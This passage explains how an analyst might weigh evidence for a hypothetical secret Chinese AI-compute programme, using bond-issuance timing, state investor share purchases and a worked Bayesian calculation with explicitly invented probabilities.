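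Changes in timing can also look like new spending. 贺 and 郭 report that provinces sold nearly 200 billion yuan more new special bonds in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is twice the invented programme's annual budget. But the full-year quota had not changed, and the central government had wanted provinces to sell the bonds earlier. An analyst who multiplied the first-quarter increase by four would have wrongly estimated 800 billion yuan of extra spending for the year, which the quota did not allow.

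Share purchases by state investors can look coordinated too, but Ebrahimi's results differ across chip-equipment companies. In all three years studied, state-owned enterprises' share of investment in Naura, a large equipment maker, fell after the Big Fund bought shares. Their share in Tianshui Huatian rose in two years and fell slightly in the third, and their share in Piotech hardly changed. These investors were all buying into an industry the central government had made a priority, which is enough to make separate decisions look like one plan.

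A calculation with invented probabilities shows how little a surge of local projects proves. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a secret programme exists. If it does, a surge is 90% likely. If it does not, a surge is still 60% likely, because provinces are responding to public policy. Seeing the surge should raise the analyst's estimate only slightly:

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 7%

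Stronger evidence would be a finding that manufacturers delivered 60 billion yuan of AI chips that no known operator seems to have received. If this finding is 50% likely with a secret programme and 5% likely without one, the estimated probability of a secret programme rises from 5% to 34%. An innocent explanation would still be more likely, such as unsold stock, private buyers or servers resold among several dealers. The analyst would next need to find out where the chips went, who supplies the electricity and whether the sites have a common operator.
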